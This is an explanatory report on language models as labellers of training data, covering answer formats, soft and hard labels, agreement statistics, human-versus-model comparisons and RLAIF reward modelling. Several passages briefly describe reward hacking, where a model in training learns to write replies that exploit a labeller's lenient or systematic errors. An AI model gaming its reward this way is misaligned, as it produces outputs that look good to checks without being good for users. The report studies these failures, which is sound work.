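# Language models as labellers of training data: how reliable their labels are and how the answer format affects them

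## What does it mean for a language model to label training data?

Labelling training data means attaching to each example the answer that a machine-learning model should learn to give. For example, the label for a social-media comment might be "toxic" or "not toxic", and the label for a pair of chatbot replies might be which one is better. People used to do nearly all of this work, many of them crowdworkers on short online jobs. Developers now use large language models for much of it. They put the example and an instruction into a prompt and record the model's answer as the label. In this report, "labeller" means the language model that assigns the label, and "item" means the text or pair of texts that it labels.

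The main attraction of labelling with a language model is that it is cheaper than paying people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 German TikTok comments, or about eight cents each, and $28 for labels from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 25,974 comments, or about a tenth of a cent each.

### What developers do with the labels

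Running a large model over a collection the size of the web costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web pages, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost roughly $46 million. The usual solution is to have the large model label a sample, train a small classifier on those labels, and run the classifier on everything else. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Essential AI had a model with 32 billion parameters label 104.6 million web pages by subject, page type, quality and other categories. It then trained a model with half a billion parameters on those labels and ran the smaller model on 23.6 billion pages, which still took about 90,000 hours of chip time. The small model's agreement with reference annotators was within 3% of the large model's.

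Developers also use labels to train reward models, which score a chatbot's replies. They build reward models because a model trained only to continue text will reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful material. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the standard steps: human annotators rank outputs, developers combine the rankings and train a reward model on them, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its outputs score higher. When a language model supplies the preferences instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

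Labels can also be used directly as the reward, without a reward model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the model in training write 16 replies to each medical or science question. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, scored every reply, and the training algorithm made high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody can inspect the full set of labels before training, because the labeller scores replies that the changing model has only just written. If the labeller regularly makes a particular mistake, the model in training can learn to write replies that trigger it.

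*PrivacyAlign* (2026) tries two of these methods on the same human annotations. In one, a language model reads the annotations for a prompt and scores new replies directly. In the other, a reward model learns from the annotations across the whole training set, then scores replies without seeing any annotations.

### One medical reply in five formats

The training set that Gunjal and colleagues released contains a question about a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood. He weighs 65 kg and has a base deficit of 40 mEq per litre, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction is dangerous.

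Suppose that a chatbot copies out the patient's blood values correctly, works through the formula and recommends the full 780 mEq. Call this reply A. A labeller could deal with it in any of these ways:

| Answer format | Question to the labeller | Answer | What the developer stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | Assess this reply. | "The arithmetic is right, but the full dose in four hours risks overcorrection." | The text, until a person or a program turns it into a label such as "unsafe" |
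| Yes/no question | Does the reply recommend a safe dose? | No | 0 |
| Pairwise choice | Which is better, reply A or reply B? (B recommends 150 mEq.) | B | The question and both replies, with B marked "chosen" and A "rejected" |
| Rating scale | How good is the reply, from 1 to 5? | 2 | 2 |
| Rubric | Does the reply meet each of these seven criteria? | Two met, five not | Seven ones and zeros, and a score of 0.32 |

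An open-ended answer contains the most information of the answer formats, but it also needs the most processing before it can serve as a label. That processing can produce a wrong label even when the model's assessment was right.

The yes/no question and the pairwise choice are both forced binary choices, meaning the labeller has two permitted answers and cannot declare a tie or abstain. The 0 in the table describes reply A alone and stays correct whatever other replies exist, whereas the pairwise label only compares two replies. If reply B had recommended 2,000 mEq, reply A would have won the comparison without becoming any safer.

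A pairwise comparison doesn't force a choice if the labeller can answer that neither reply is better. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave their labellers this option, and 20% of the human labels in their pairwise data used it. A forced format would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues gave each rubric criterion a weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria, which is 5.3 for the acidosis question. Reply A applies the right formula (1.0) and uses the patient's data (0.7), but it fails on the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction, the need for caution and the warning about overcorrection. The remaining criterion (0.7)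 is that the reply should show the steps of the calculation *before noting the adjusted dose*. Reply A shows the steps but has no adjusted dose, so a strict labeller answers no and the score is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A lenient labeller answers yes, which raises the score to 0.45.

Half-met criteria of this sort are a common source of labelling errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 cases in which a labeller credited a criterion that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the reply contained only one.

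Part of what ends up in a dataset comes from the answer format, so a developer who collects ratings can't assume that preferences derived from them later will match the ones annotators would state directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this with 33 student annotators, who labelled the same 720 items twice, once by rating each reply from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two replies. The preference implied by an annotator's ratings matched the preference that the same annotator stated on 60% of items, or on 88% if "neither" counts as compatible with anything. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant, which probably widened the gap between the formats.

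### Reading the answer: hard and soft labels

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Developers can therefore take its answer from the text it writes or from the probabilities it computes.

The most obvious label is the text the model writes. Software can prevent answers like "it depends" by setting the probability of every token outside the permitted answers to zero. Dsouza and Kovatchev did this, then took the most probable remaining answer. The result is a hard label, which is a single answer with no other information.

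Developers can also take the label from the model's probabilities. For example, when asked whether reply A recommends a safe dose, the model might give 0.27 to "Yes", 0.63 to "No" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens. Dividing the first two figures by their sum gives 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.70 for "No". This pair is a soft label. The hard label would be "No" whether the probability of "No" was 0.70 or 0.99. Developers have to check against labelled items whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.70 are right 70% of the time.

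Soft labels can also come from several people's votes. Hakimi and colleagues had groups of human annotators label their test comments, then scored their classifiers against both the majority vote and probabilities estimated from the individual votes. If two out of three annotators find a comment hostile, its hard label is "hostile" and its soft label is near two thirds. That number describes how people divided over the comment, whereas the model's 0.70 describes how one system spread its probability over the possible answers.

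### Agreement and chance

The simplest way to score a labeller is to measure its agreement with reference labels, which usually come from people. Agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match, and it can be very misleading when one answer is rare.

Take 100 items of which 10 are harmful, and a labeller that always answers "harmless". Its agreement with the correct labels is 90%, and it has found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

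kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends only on how often the reference and the labeller use each label. Here the reference is "harmless" for 90% of items and the labeller answers "harmless" for all of them, so they would agree on 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of items by chance. Their observed agreement is also 90%, so the numerator of kappa, observed agreement minus chance agreement, is zero, and so is kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

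Percentage agreement can differ widely from kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The three domain experts in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) agreed on 92.6% of labels, but their kappa was 0.067 because they labelled nearly every item "correct". In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a language model and a human annotator agreed on slightly fewer labels, 90.6%, but their kappa was 0.81. The sample contained 250 items that the model had labelled harmful and 250 that it had labelled clean, so chance agreement was 50%.

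Kappa, however, is unstable when labels are rare. If the labeller in the example above correctly flags just one of the 10 harmful items, agreement rises only from 90% to 91%, but kappa rises from 0 to 0.17. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same instability for Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two annotators. In four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, human annotators agreed on over 85% of items, yet alpha was below 0.45. In samples of 100 texts, changing a single label could change alpha a great deal. For rare categories, therefore, both low kappa and high agreement are weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

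Neither figure shows whether a labeller's errors are too lenient or too strict. Mahmoud and colleagues tested candidate labellers on medical rubric criteria, using the majority vote of three stronger models as the reference. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly denied credit for 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, agreed on 61.9%, wrongly credited 37.1% and wrongly denied credit for only 1.0%, so almost all of its errors would inflate the reward.

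### Reliability and validity

A labeller is reliable if it gives the same item the same label each time. It is valid if its labels measure what they are supposed to measure. A labeller that answered "yes, the dose is safe" whenever a reply contained a number followed by "mEq" would be perfectly reliable, because it would always give the same reply the same label. But it would not be valid, because it would not check whether the dose was safe.

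Real labellers can come close to this. Dsouza and Kovatchev set their models to always produce the same output for the same input, but three of the four produced labels that correlated with human labels at only 0.2 to 0.25, and the smallest showed no correlation. These were small models from 2024, and current ones do far better, but testing repeatability would not reveal this problem in either. People are not fully repeatable. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators who were asked some questions twice gave the same answer 82% of the time.

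Validity is harder to test because it requires some idea of what the label depends on. As one check, *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) proposes deleting all the environmental content from a political speech and having the model rate again how pro-environment the speech is. If the rating does not fall, the model was relying on something else, such as the speaker's party.

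### Why agreement with people is not accuracy

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) notes that agreement with a human annotator is the same as accuracy if that annotator's labels are treated as the ground truth. But people make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes on measured accuracy is easy to calculate.

Let human annotators mislabel a share *h* of the items and the labeller a share *m*. Assume that there are two possible answers and that the errors are independent, so that a human mistake on an item makes a model mistake there neither more nor less likely. The two labels match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because with two answers there is only one wrong answer to give:

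agreement = (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*) + *hm*

If the human errs on 15% of items (*h*) and the model on 10% (*m*), they agree on 78%, because both are right on 76.5% and both are wrong on 1.5%. Someone who mistook that agreement for accuracy would estimate the model's error rate at 22%, more than twice the true 10%. Two humans who each err on 15% of items agree with each other on only 74.5%, and a labeller that made no errors would agree with one of them on no more than 85%.

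The agreement rate also depends on the choice of reference. If three such humans vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 6% of items, and using the majority vote as the reference raises the same labeller's agreement from 78% to 85%. In a healthcare study in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), one model agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

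The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that errors are independent. The assumption holds when researchers create the errors at random. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), for example, flipped labels at random to simulate a worse classifier and computed the resulting error with the same formula. Naturally occurring mistakes are often systematic, meaning that they follow some feature of the item. For example, both the annotator and the model may mislabel a long, confident reply that gives a wrong dose.

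If *s* is the share of items that both get wrong, agreement is 1 − *h* − *m* + 2*s*, whatever the cause of the overlap. With the same error rates of 15% for the human and 10% for the model, agreement is 75% if the two never err on the same item and 95% if the human also errs wherever the model does. Nor can the model's error rate be inferred from agreement alone. A labeller that is wrong on 25% of items, and shares 9 of those 25 points with the human, has the same 78% agreement as the labeller above that is wrong on 10%.

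Comparing models with one another does not solve this problem. When Dsouza and Kovatchev derived preferences from the probabilities each model assigned to the two replies, most of the model pairs they compared had a kappa above 0.8, while agreement between the models and the students was only moderate. This could be because the models shared a sound judgment that the students lacked, or because the models shared a bias. Mahmoud and colleagues accordingly describe their panel as a stronger reference and "not ground truth". They also found that its members agreed with human graders about as closely as human graders agree with one another.

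## How closely do a model's labels match human labels?

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) was one of the first systematic comparisons of a language model's labels with those of paid workers. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online jobs, followed the same written instructions to label tweets and news articles. Most of the 6,183 texts were about how social-media companies moderate content. The tasks ranged from a yes/no question about whether a text was relevant to choosing which of 14 policy frames it used.

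Gilardi and colleagues trained political science students to produce the reference labels. Two students labelled each text, and the researchers computed accuracy only on texts where both chose the same label. The claim that GPT-3.5 "outperforms" crowd workers therefore means that it matched the students' labels more often than the crowd workers did, by about 25 percentage points on average. The study could not show that the model was better than the students, because any label that differed from theirs counted as an error.

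Excluding the texts on which the students disagreed removed many of the hardest items. The students agreed on the label for 79% of texts on average, so about a fifth were excluded, which probably raised the scores of both the model and the crowd workers. Even so, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the yes/no relevance questions ranged from 83% on tweets by members of Congress to 59% on a new sample of tweets from January 2023, where it often mislabelled tweets about the suspension of particular users.

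Gilardi and colleagues also reported higher "intercoder agreement" for GPT-3.5 (91% at its default setting and 97% at a less random one) than for the students (79%). But the students' figure compares two people, while the model's figures compare two runs of the same model. The model's figures therefore measure its reliability, but not whether its labels were valid.

### Good on one question, poor on the next

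Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching (2023), in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, had GPT-4 redo 27 labelling tasks from 11 datasets used in recent social science articles. Pangakis and Wolken (2024) extended the analysis in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. The datasets came from password-protected archives or directly from their authors, so the human labels were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. The researchers turned every task into yes/no questions about single texts.

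GPT-4's median accuracy across tasks was 85%, and its lowest was 67%. High accuracy was easy to reach because the correct answer to most of these questions was "no". Pangakis and colleagues therefore also reported precision, the share of the model's "yes" labels that are right, and recall, the share of true "yes" items that the model labels "yes".

Toxicity labelling shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, and that a labeller flags 45 of them along with 95 of the 950 harmless ones. It is right on 90% of comments and its recall is also 90%, but its precision is 45/140, or 32%. The usual summary of precision and recall is F1:

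F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For this labeller F1 is 0.47.

A balanced test sample can hide missed cases. The kappa of 0.81 for harmful content in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* came from a sample in which the model had flagged half the items. If 5% of the items a labeller calls clean are harmful, its agreement on such a sample still looks high. But in a collection where it flags only 2% of items, it would miss more harmful items than it found.

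GPT-4's median F1 across the 27 tasks was 0.71, with a range of 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that most of the model's "yes" labels were wrong, or it missed more than half of the true cases, or both. Recall was higher than precision on 20 of the 27 tasks, so the model more often gave too many "yes" labels than too few. On one collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one question and 0.26 for another, so a good result on one question is weak evidence about another, even when the texts are the same.

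Pangakis and Wolken found that GPT-4 did well on tasks close to summarising the text, but poorly when it had to distinguish between national, racial and religious identities or infer something about the conversation around a message.

### Survey answers

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer studies have used harder material. *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) used 5,072 answers in which members of a German survey panel explained why they took part. The labeller assigned each answer to one of 22 categories, such as "incentive", "fun" or "help science". Two survey researchers had already labelled the answers independently and agreed with a kappa of 0.91, so the categories were clear to people who knew the scheme.

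The table gives each model's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores across the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| What the labeller received | GPT-4o | Mistral NeMo | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Names and descriptions | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Names and one example of each category | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
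| Further training on 4,048 human-labelled answers | 0.87 | not tested | not tested |

The models did worst on the catch-all categories. Without further training, they scored around 0.9 on "incentive", "interest" and "fun", but between 0.02 and 0.3 on "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics". The human coders had put blanks, "don't know" and entries like "xxx" under "no reason", and GPT-4o gave no usable category for more than 60% of the answers in that group. A model can hardly infer this coding convention from the category's name, but it can learn it from examples. Most of the gain from further training came from the catch-all categories.

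The models' labels were also highly repeatable. Mistral NeMo gave the same labels in two runs, yet its macro F1 was 0.40 when given only category names.

More recent models have done better than trained students on a comparable task. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, a discussion paper from the German research cluster ECONtribute, Hudde and Taflinger (2026) analysed answers from 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 about whether they would date a supporter of a given political party. The two researchers developed 15 codes, such as "unwilling: different values" and "willing: politics is irrelevant", and discussed their coding until they agreed on the labels, which served as the reference. They gave the same instructions, about two pages long, to two master's students and eight models.

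The students' labels had kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the reference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.72 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.71, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also did significantly better than the students. The smallest models, GPT-5 nano and Mistral Small 4, did considerably worse. As in the 2023 comparison, the best models matched a human reference more closely than other humans did, but by a much smaller margin, and this time the researchers kept the difficult items in.

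Both students chose the researchers' code on 56% of the answers, and the models nearly always chose it too. On the remaining answers, every model's kappa was much lower. A single agreement figure therefore depends heavily on how many ambiguous items the sample contains. If two studies report different figures, the reason may be their texts more than their labellers.

### What makes good labels more likely

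Models tend to label more accurately when the question is clear. In Gilardi and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 was more accurate on tasks where the trained students agreed more often. The correlation was moderate (0.46) and based on a small number of tasks, but it fits the pattern in Hudde and Taflinger's answers. When Pangakis and colleagues clarified their instructions after looking at GPT-4's mistakes, accuracy and F1 usually rose only a little, and recall fell on more tasks than it rose on.

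In the German study, descriptions and examples helped the weaker models most, raising macro F1 by as much as 0.18 for Mistral NeMo and Llama but only 0.04 for GPT-4o. Some models, however, seem too weak to benefit. When Hudde and Taflinger put 200 hand-labelled answers into the prompt, labels improved for every model except GPT-5 nano, the weakest of the eight.

Von der Heyde and colleagues found that scores tended to be lower for rarer categories, except for the catch-all categories, which were common but badly labelled. The rare categories may be the ones a developer most wants to find.

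There is less evidence on how the language of a text affects label accuracy. The German study had no matching English data, so we cannot tell from its scores how much using German rather than English lowered them. The earlier studies it reviews had mixed results. Törnberg (2024) found that GPT-4 could label social-media posts in languages other than English, while Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg (2024) found it slower and less accurate on such posts than on English ones. Both studies tested fairly simple questions.

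Model strength matters more consistently. Hudde and Taflinger tested models from three companies, and the more advanced model from each company was more accurate. Labelling all 1,419 answers cost little with every model, for example $1.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 and two cents with Mistral Small 4.

Within a single task, repeated runs can help identify less reliable labels. Pangakis and colleagues had GPT-4 label each text at least seven times at a setting that adds some randomness. It gave the same label every time on 85% of texts, and its accuracy on those was 19 percentage points higher than on the others. Repeatable labels can still be wrong, as they often were in the German result, because a model may misunderstand a text the same way on every run.

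### Whether the labels lead to the same conclusions

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and a labeller that matches people on most items can still get the comparison wrong. Suppose 30% of posts from each of two parties are hostile. A labeller finds 90% of the hostile posts from both, but it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts from one party and 12% of those from the other, perhaps because the second party's slang sounds aggressive. The labeller is right on 91% of all posts, but its labels give hostility rates of 30.5% and 35.4%. With 2,000 posts from each party, that difference would be highly significant in a standard test.

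Hudde and Taflinger checked for this kind of failure. In an experiment within their survey, respondents rated fictional dating profiles, some of which showed the person's party. Showing a party from the other political side reduced romantic interest sharply among respondents whose written answers put them in the "unwilling" group, moderately among those who set conditions, and hardly at all among the "willing". These estimates were almost identical whether the groups came from the researchers' labels, the students' or the models'.

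This result is encouraging, but it covers only one conclusion, and the test was fairly forgiving. The analysis merged the 15 codes into four broad groups, so confusing two reasons for being unwilling did not affect the result. The differences between "unwilling" and "willing" respondents were also large.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, using 18 models and several prompts to produce 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos express more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They use the term "LLM hacking" for a wrong conclusion caused by a researcher's choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

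About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the best models tested, and about half were wrong with small models. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one that the reference labels gave, usually by falling on the other side of the conventional significance threshold, *p* = 0.05. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and frames with some models. Some of these errors must be small shifts across the significance threshold, which is arbitrary, and error rates did approach 70% for hypotheses near it. This also helps explain why Hudde and Taflinger's large effect held with every labeller.

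Deliberate manipulation was far easier. By picking among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, and could have reversed the direction of 68% of the real effects. Yet the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of error. These findings are compatible because the average risk is the chance that one reasonable set-up gives a wrong conclusion, while manipulation needs only one bad set-up among many. If each set-up had a 10% chance of producing a false positive, and their errors were independent, 20 set-ups would produce at least one 88% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real set-ups share many errors. If a researcher reports only the chosen set-up, readers cannot tell whether it was picked for its result.

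Better labels reduced the risk but did not remove it. Label accuracy accounted for 8% of the explained variation, compared with 21% for task characteristics. Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between the risk and agreement among human annotators. The studies above suggest that clear criteria make matching labels more likely, but such criteria do not guarantee sound conclusions from those labels. A comparison between groups depends on whether the remaining errors fall evenly across them.

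Many researchers do not check how closely a model's labels match human labels. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using language models for labelling in social science. Of the 85 that recommended it at least under some conditions, 48 did not address validating the model.

### The human standard

All of these scores depend on who supplied the reference labels. In the 2023 comparison, two crowd workers gave the same label to only 56% of texts, even though the researchers had accepted only workers with good records. Two trained students agreed on 79%. A model that only matched the crowd workers would not be a good labeller. The German survey researchers, with their kappa of 0.91, set a much higher standard.

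For a company, the fair comparison may be between a model and the people who would otherwise do the labelling. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (Tsymbalov, 2025) describes such a comparison for Russian customer-support messages. Highly qualified experts, who were too expensive for routine use, supplied reference labels for 18,000 yes/no questions and 12,000 choices among five categories. The company's regular annotators and several openly available models then labelled the same items. A model counts as better only if it equals or beats the regular annotators on every measure when both are scored against the experts' labels.

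Even experts cannot settle every item, because some texts support more than one reading. One of Hudde and Taflinger's respondents did not care about political parties and would date a Republican "as long as they have common sense". The researchers coded this as conditional willingness, but a reader could just as reasonably code it as politics being irrelevant. Neither student chose the researchers' code on 17% of answers. Some of these must be careless mistakes by the students, but on others the researchers' reading may be one of several, and a model that disagrees with it has not clearly made an error.

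Labels described as human may not always come from humans. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, covers contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors. Two said that people had lost their work for using AI, and one admitted using it. Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors, told Cox that it forbids the practice and removes anyone it catches.

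Anonymous workers gave the magazine New Scientist similar accounts, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Incest" in Artificial Intelligence). One worker called the practice widespread and said that only careless people get caught. Another had used AI against the rules before his employer promoted him to a job catching others who did the same. A third feared losing her income, so she began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines, and she ended up passing everything through one.

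These reports show that some paid raters do this, but they rest on a handful of anonymous people, give no rate, and don't concern the annotators in the studies above. The practice would probably inflate measured agreement. For example, suppose a labeller agrees with honest annotators on 78% of items. If a fifth of the reference labels secretly come from a chatbot that agrees with the labeller on 95% of items, measured agreement rises to 81%, although the labeller is no better than before.

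Careless raters have the opposite effect and lower the agreement. Another contractor told Cox about either choosing between replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. If a fifth of the reference labels were random answers to yes/no questions, the same labeller's agreement would fall to 72%.

Catching either kind of rater is hard. The documents that Cox obtained tell reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to look at the overall pattern of someone's work for signs such as repetitive words, frequent dashes and suspiciously fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in written comments. When a worker answers just "yes" or "no", a reviewer can check only the worker's speed or, as one of New Scientist's interviewees described, screenshots taken at random moments.

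## How does a model label preferences, and do those labels train as well as human ones?

Most of the labels discussed so far put a single text into a category. Researchers can test preference labels, which developers mainly use to train reward models, in two ways. They can measure how often the model's labels agree with people's, or they can train one chatbot on the model's preferences and another on human preferences, then ask people which chatbot's replies they like better.

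### Constitutional AI

RLAIF began at Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot to avoid harmful replies without using any human labels of harm. They started from a chatbot trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a language model had written the rest. The chatbot criticised and rewrote its own replies, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten versions. They then produced preference labels in four steps:

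1. The new model writes two replies to a prompt.
2. A program draws one of 16 written principles at random. One of them asks which reply is less harmful and tells the labeller to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
3. A separate model, the labeller, receives a few worked examples, the conversation, the principle and the two replies, marked (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:".
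4. The researchers read the log-probabilities that the labeller gives to "(A)" and "(B)", and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

The result is a soft label for a pairwise choice. One comparison per prompt gave 182,831 labels, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness to train a single reward model. The labeller therefore replaced people on only one of the two criteria. It judged each pair by one of 16 principles, and the researchers found that varying the principle made the reward model more robust than using the same one for every label.

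Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they were on test comparisons the researchers had written.

The labeller's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it wrote a chain of thought first. The reasoning made larger models more accurate on the test comparisons, but it usually ended by naming the better option, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1 even for pairs that were hard to separate. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 0.40 and 0.60, so that 0.98 became 0.60 and 0.03 became 0.40. Clamping to between 0.20 and 0.80 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the trained chatbot gave more extreme replies. The researchers based these comparisons of label types on their reading of the chatbot's output and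 gave no figures.

### How preference labels become a reward

A reward model gives each reply a single number, but a preference label concerns two replies. Developers usually connect them with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two replies, the probability that A wins the comparison is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

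Equal scores give reply A a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that to 0.73. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 points to every reply's score would not change it. The scores therefore show how a reply compares with others, but not whether it is good enough.

Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probability *p* comes close to the label *q*, the labeller's probability that A is better. The quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy loss:

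loss = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

With a hard label for A, *q* is 1 and the loss reduces to −log *p*. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, so no finite gap minimises it. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when *p* equals *q*, which happens at a finite gap of log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

| Label for A (*q*) | Gap in scores that fits it best |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 |
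| 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 1 (hard label) | No limit |

A real reward model cannot fit each pair separately, because it scores thousands of replies with the same parameters, but the table still suggests why clamping made the chatbot milder. A label of 0.98 trains the reward model towards a score gap of 3.89, while the clamped label of 0.60 favours the same reply but trains the model towards a gap of only 0.41.

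Soft labels also limit the damage from close calls, as long as the labeller's probabilities reflect its uncertainty. Each pair changes the gap between the two replies' scores in proportion to *q* − *p*, where *q* is the label and *p* is the reward model's current probability. If the reward model scores both replies equally, *p* is 0.5, so a label of 0.55 moves the gap a tenth as much as a hard label of 1 (0.05 against 0.5).

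During reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the chatbot drifts too far from its starting point, because it may otherwise produce odd text that happens to score well. Bai and colleagues still ran into this problem when they trained their chatbot too much. It became overly harsh and added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

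Crowd workers judged the chatbot trained on AI harm labels to be more harmless than one trained on human labels for both criteria. However, these workers had been told to prefer replies that explained a refusal. When the researchers collected the human harm labels earlier, they had asked only for the more harmless reply, which favoured evasive answers like "I can't answer that". Some of the AI labels' advantage may therefore come from principles that matched the test instructions better. A practical benefit of a model labeller is that a developer who changes their mind about what makes a good reply can edit the principles and have the model relabel everything, instead of buying new human labels.

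### Google's comparison of human and AI preferences

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, isolated the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. Existing datasets contained human preferences for all three. The AI labels came from PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023.

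Their prompt asked the labeller to answer "1" or "2". They turned the log-probabilities of those two tokens into a soft label with a softmax, the same rescaling that Bai and colleagues used. For chain-of-thought labels, the labeller first wrote an explanation. They then added this explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2".

Language models tend to favour an option because of its position in the prompt, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so most. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, with the replies in both orders, and averaged the results. If a reply gets 0.70 when shown first and 0.40 when shown second, hard labels from the two runs contradict each other, because the reply wins one and loses the other. Averaging the scores gives a soft label of 0.55, a slight preference. If a labeller considered only position and gave 0.90 to whichever reply came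 first, both replies would average 0.50, and the pair would barely affect a reward model that scored them equally. Averaging thus turns a strong position bias into weak labels instead of wrong ones. Even with two runs per comparison, Lee and colleagues estimated a cost of $0.06 per comparison with GPT-4 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human annotator.

Agreement is the percentage of soft labels whose more probable answer matches the human preference. The table shows agreement for the largest labeller.

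| Prompt | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instruction, two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Short instruction, chain of thought | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instruction, chain of thought | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instruction, chain of thought, two worked examples | 76.8 | 67.4 | 69.2 |

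Chain of thought helped on every task with the short instruction but made little difference with the detailed one. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%. Each figure comes from 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so the sampling error is roughly 0.7 percentage points and a gap of half a point could easily be chance. Sampling 16 chains of thought and averaging the labels also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2% depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. Bai and colleagues had found a small gain from averaging five chains.

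The labeller's size mattered far more than the prompt. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0% with the large PaLM 2 model to 73.8% with the small one and 62.7% with the extra-small one.

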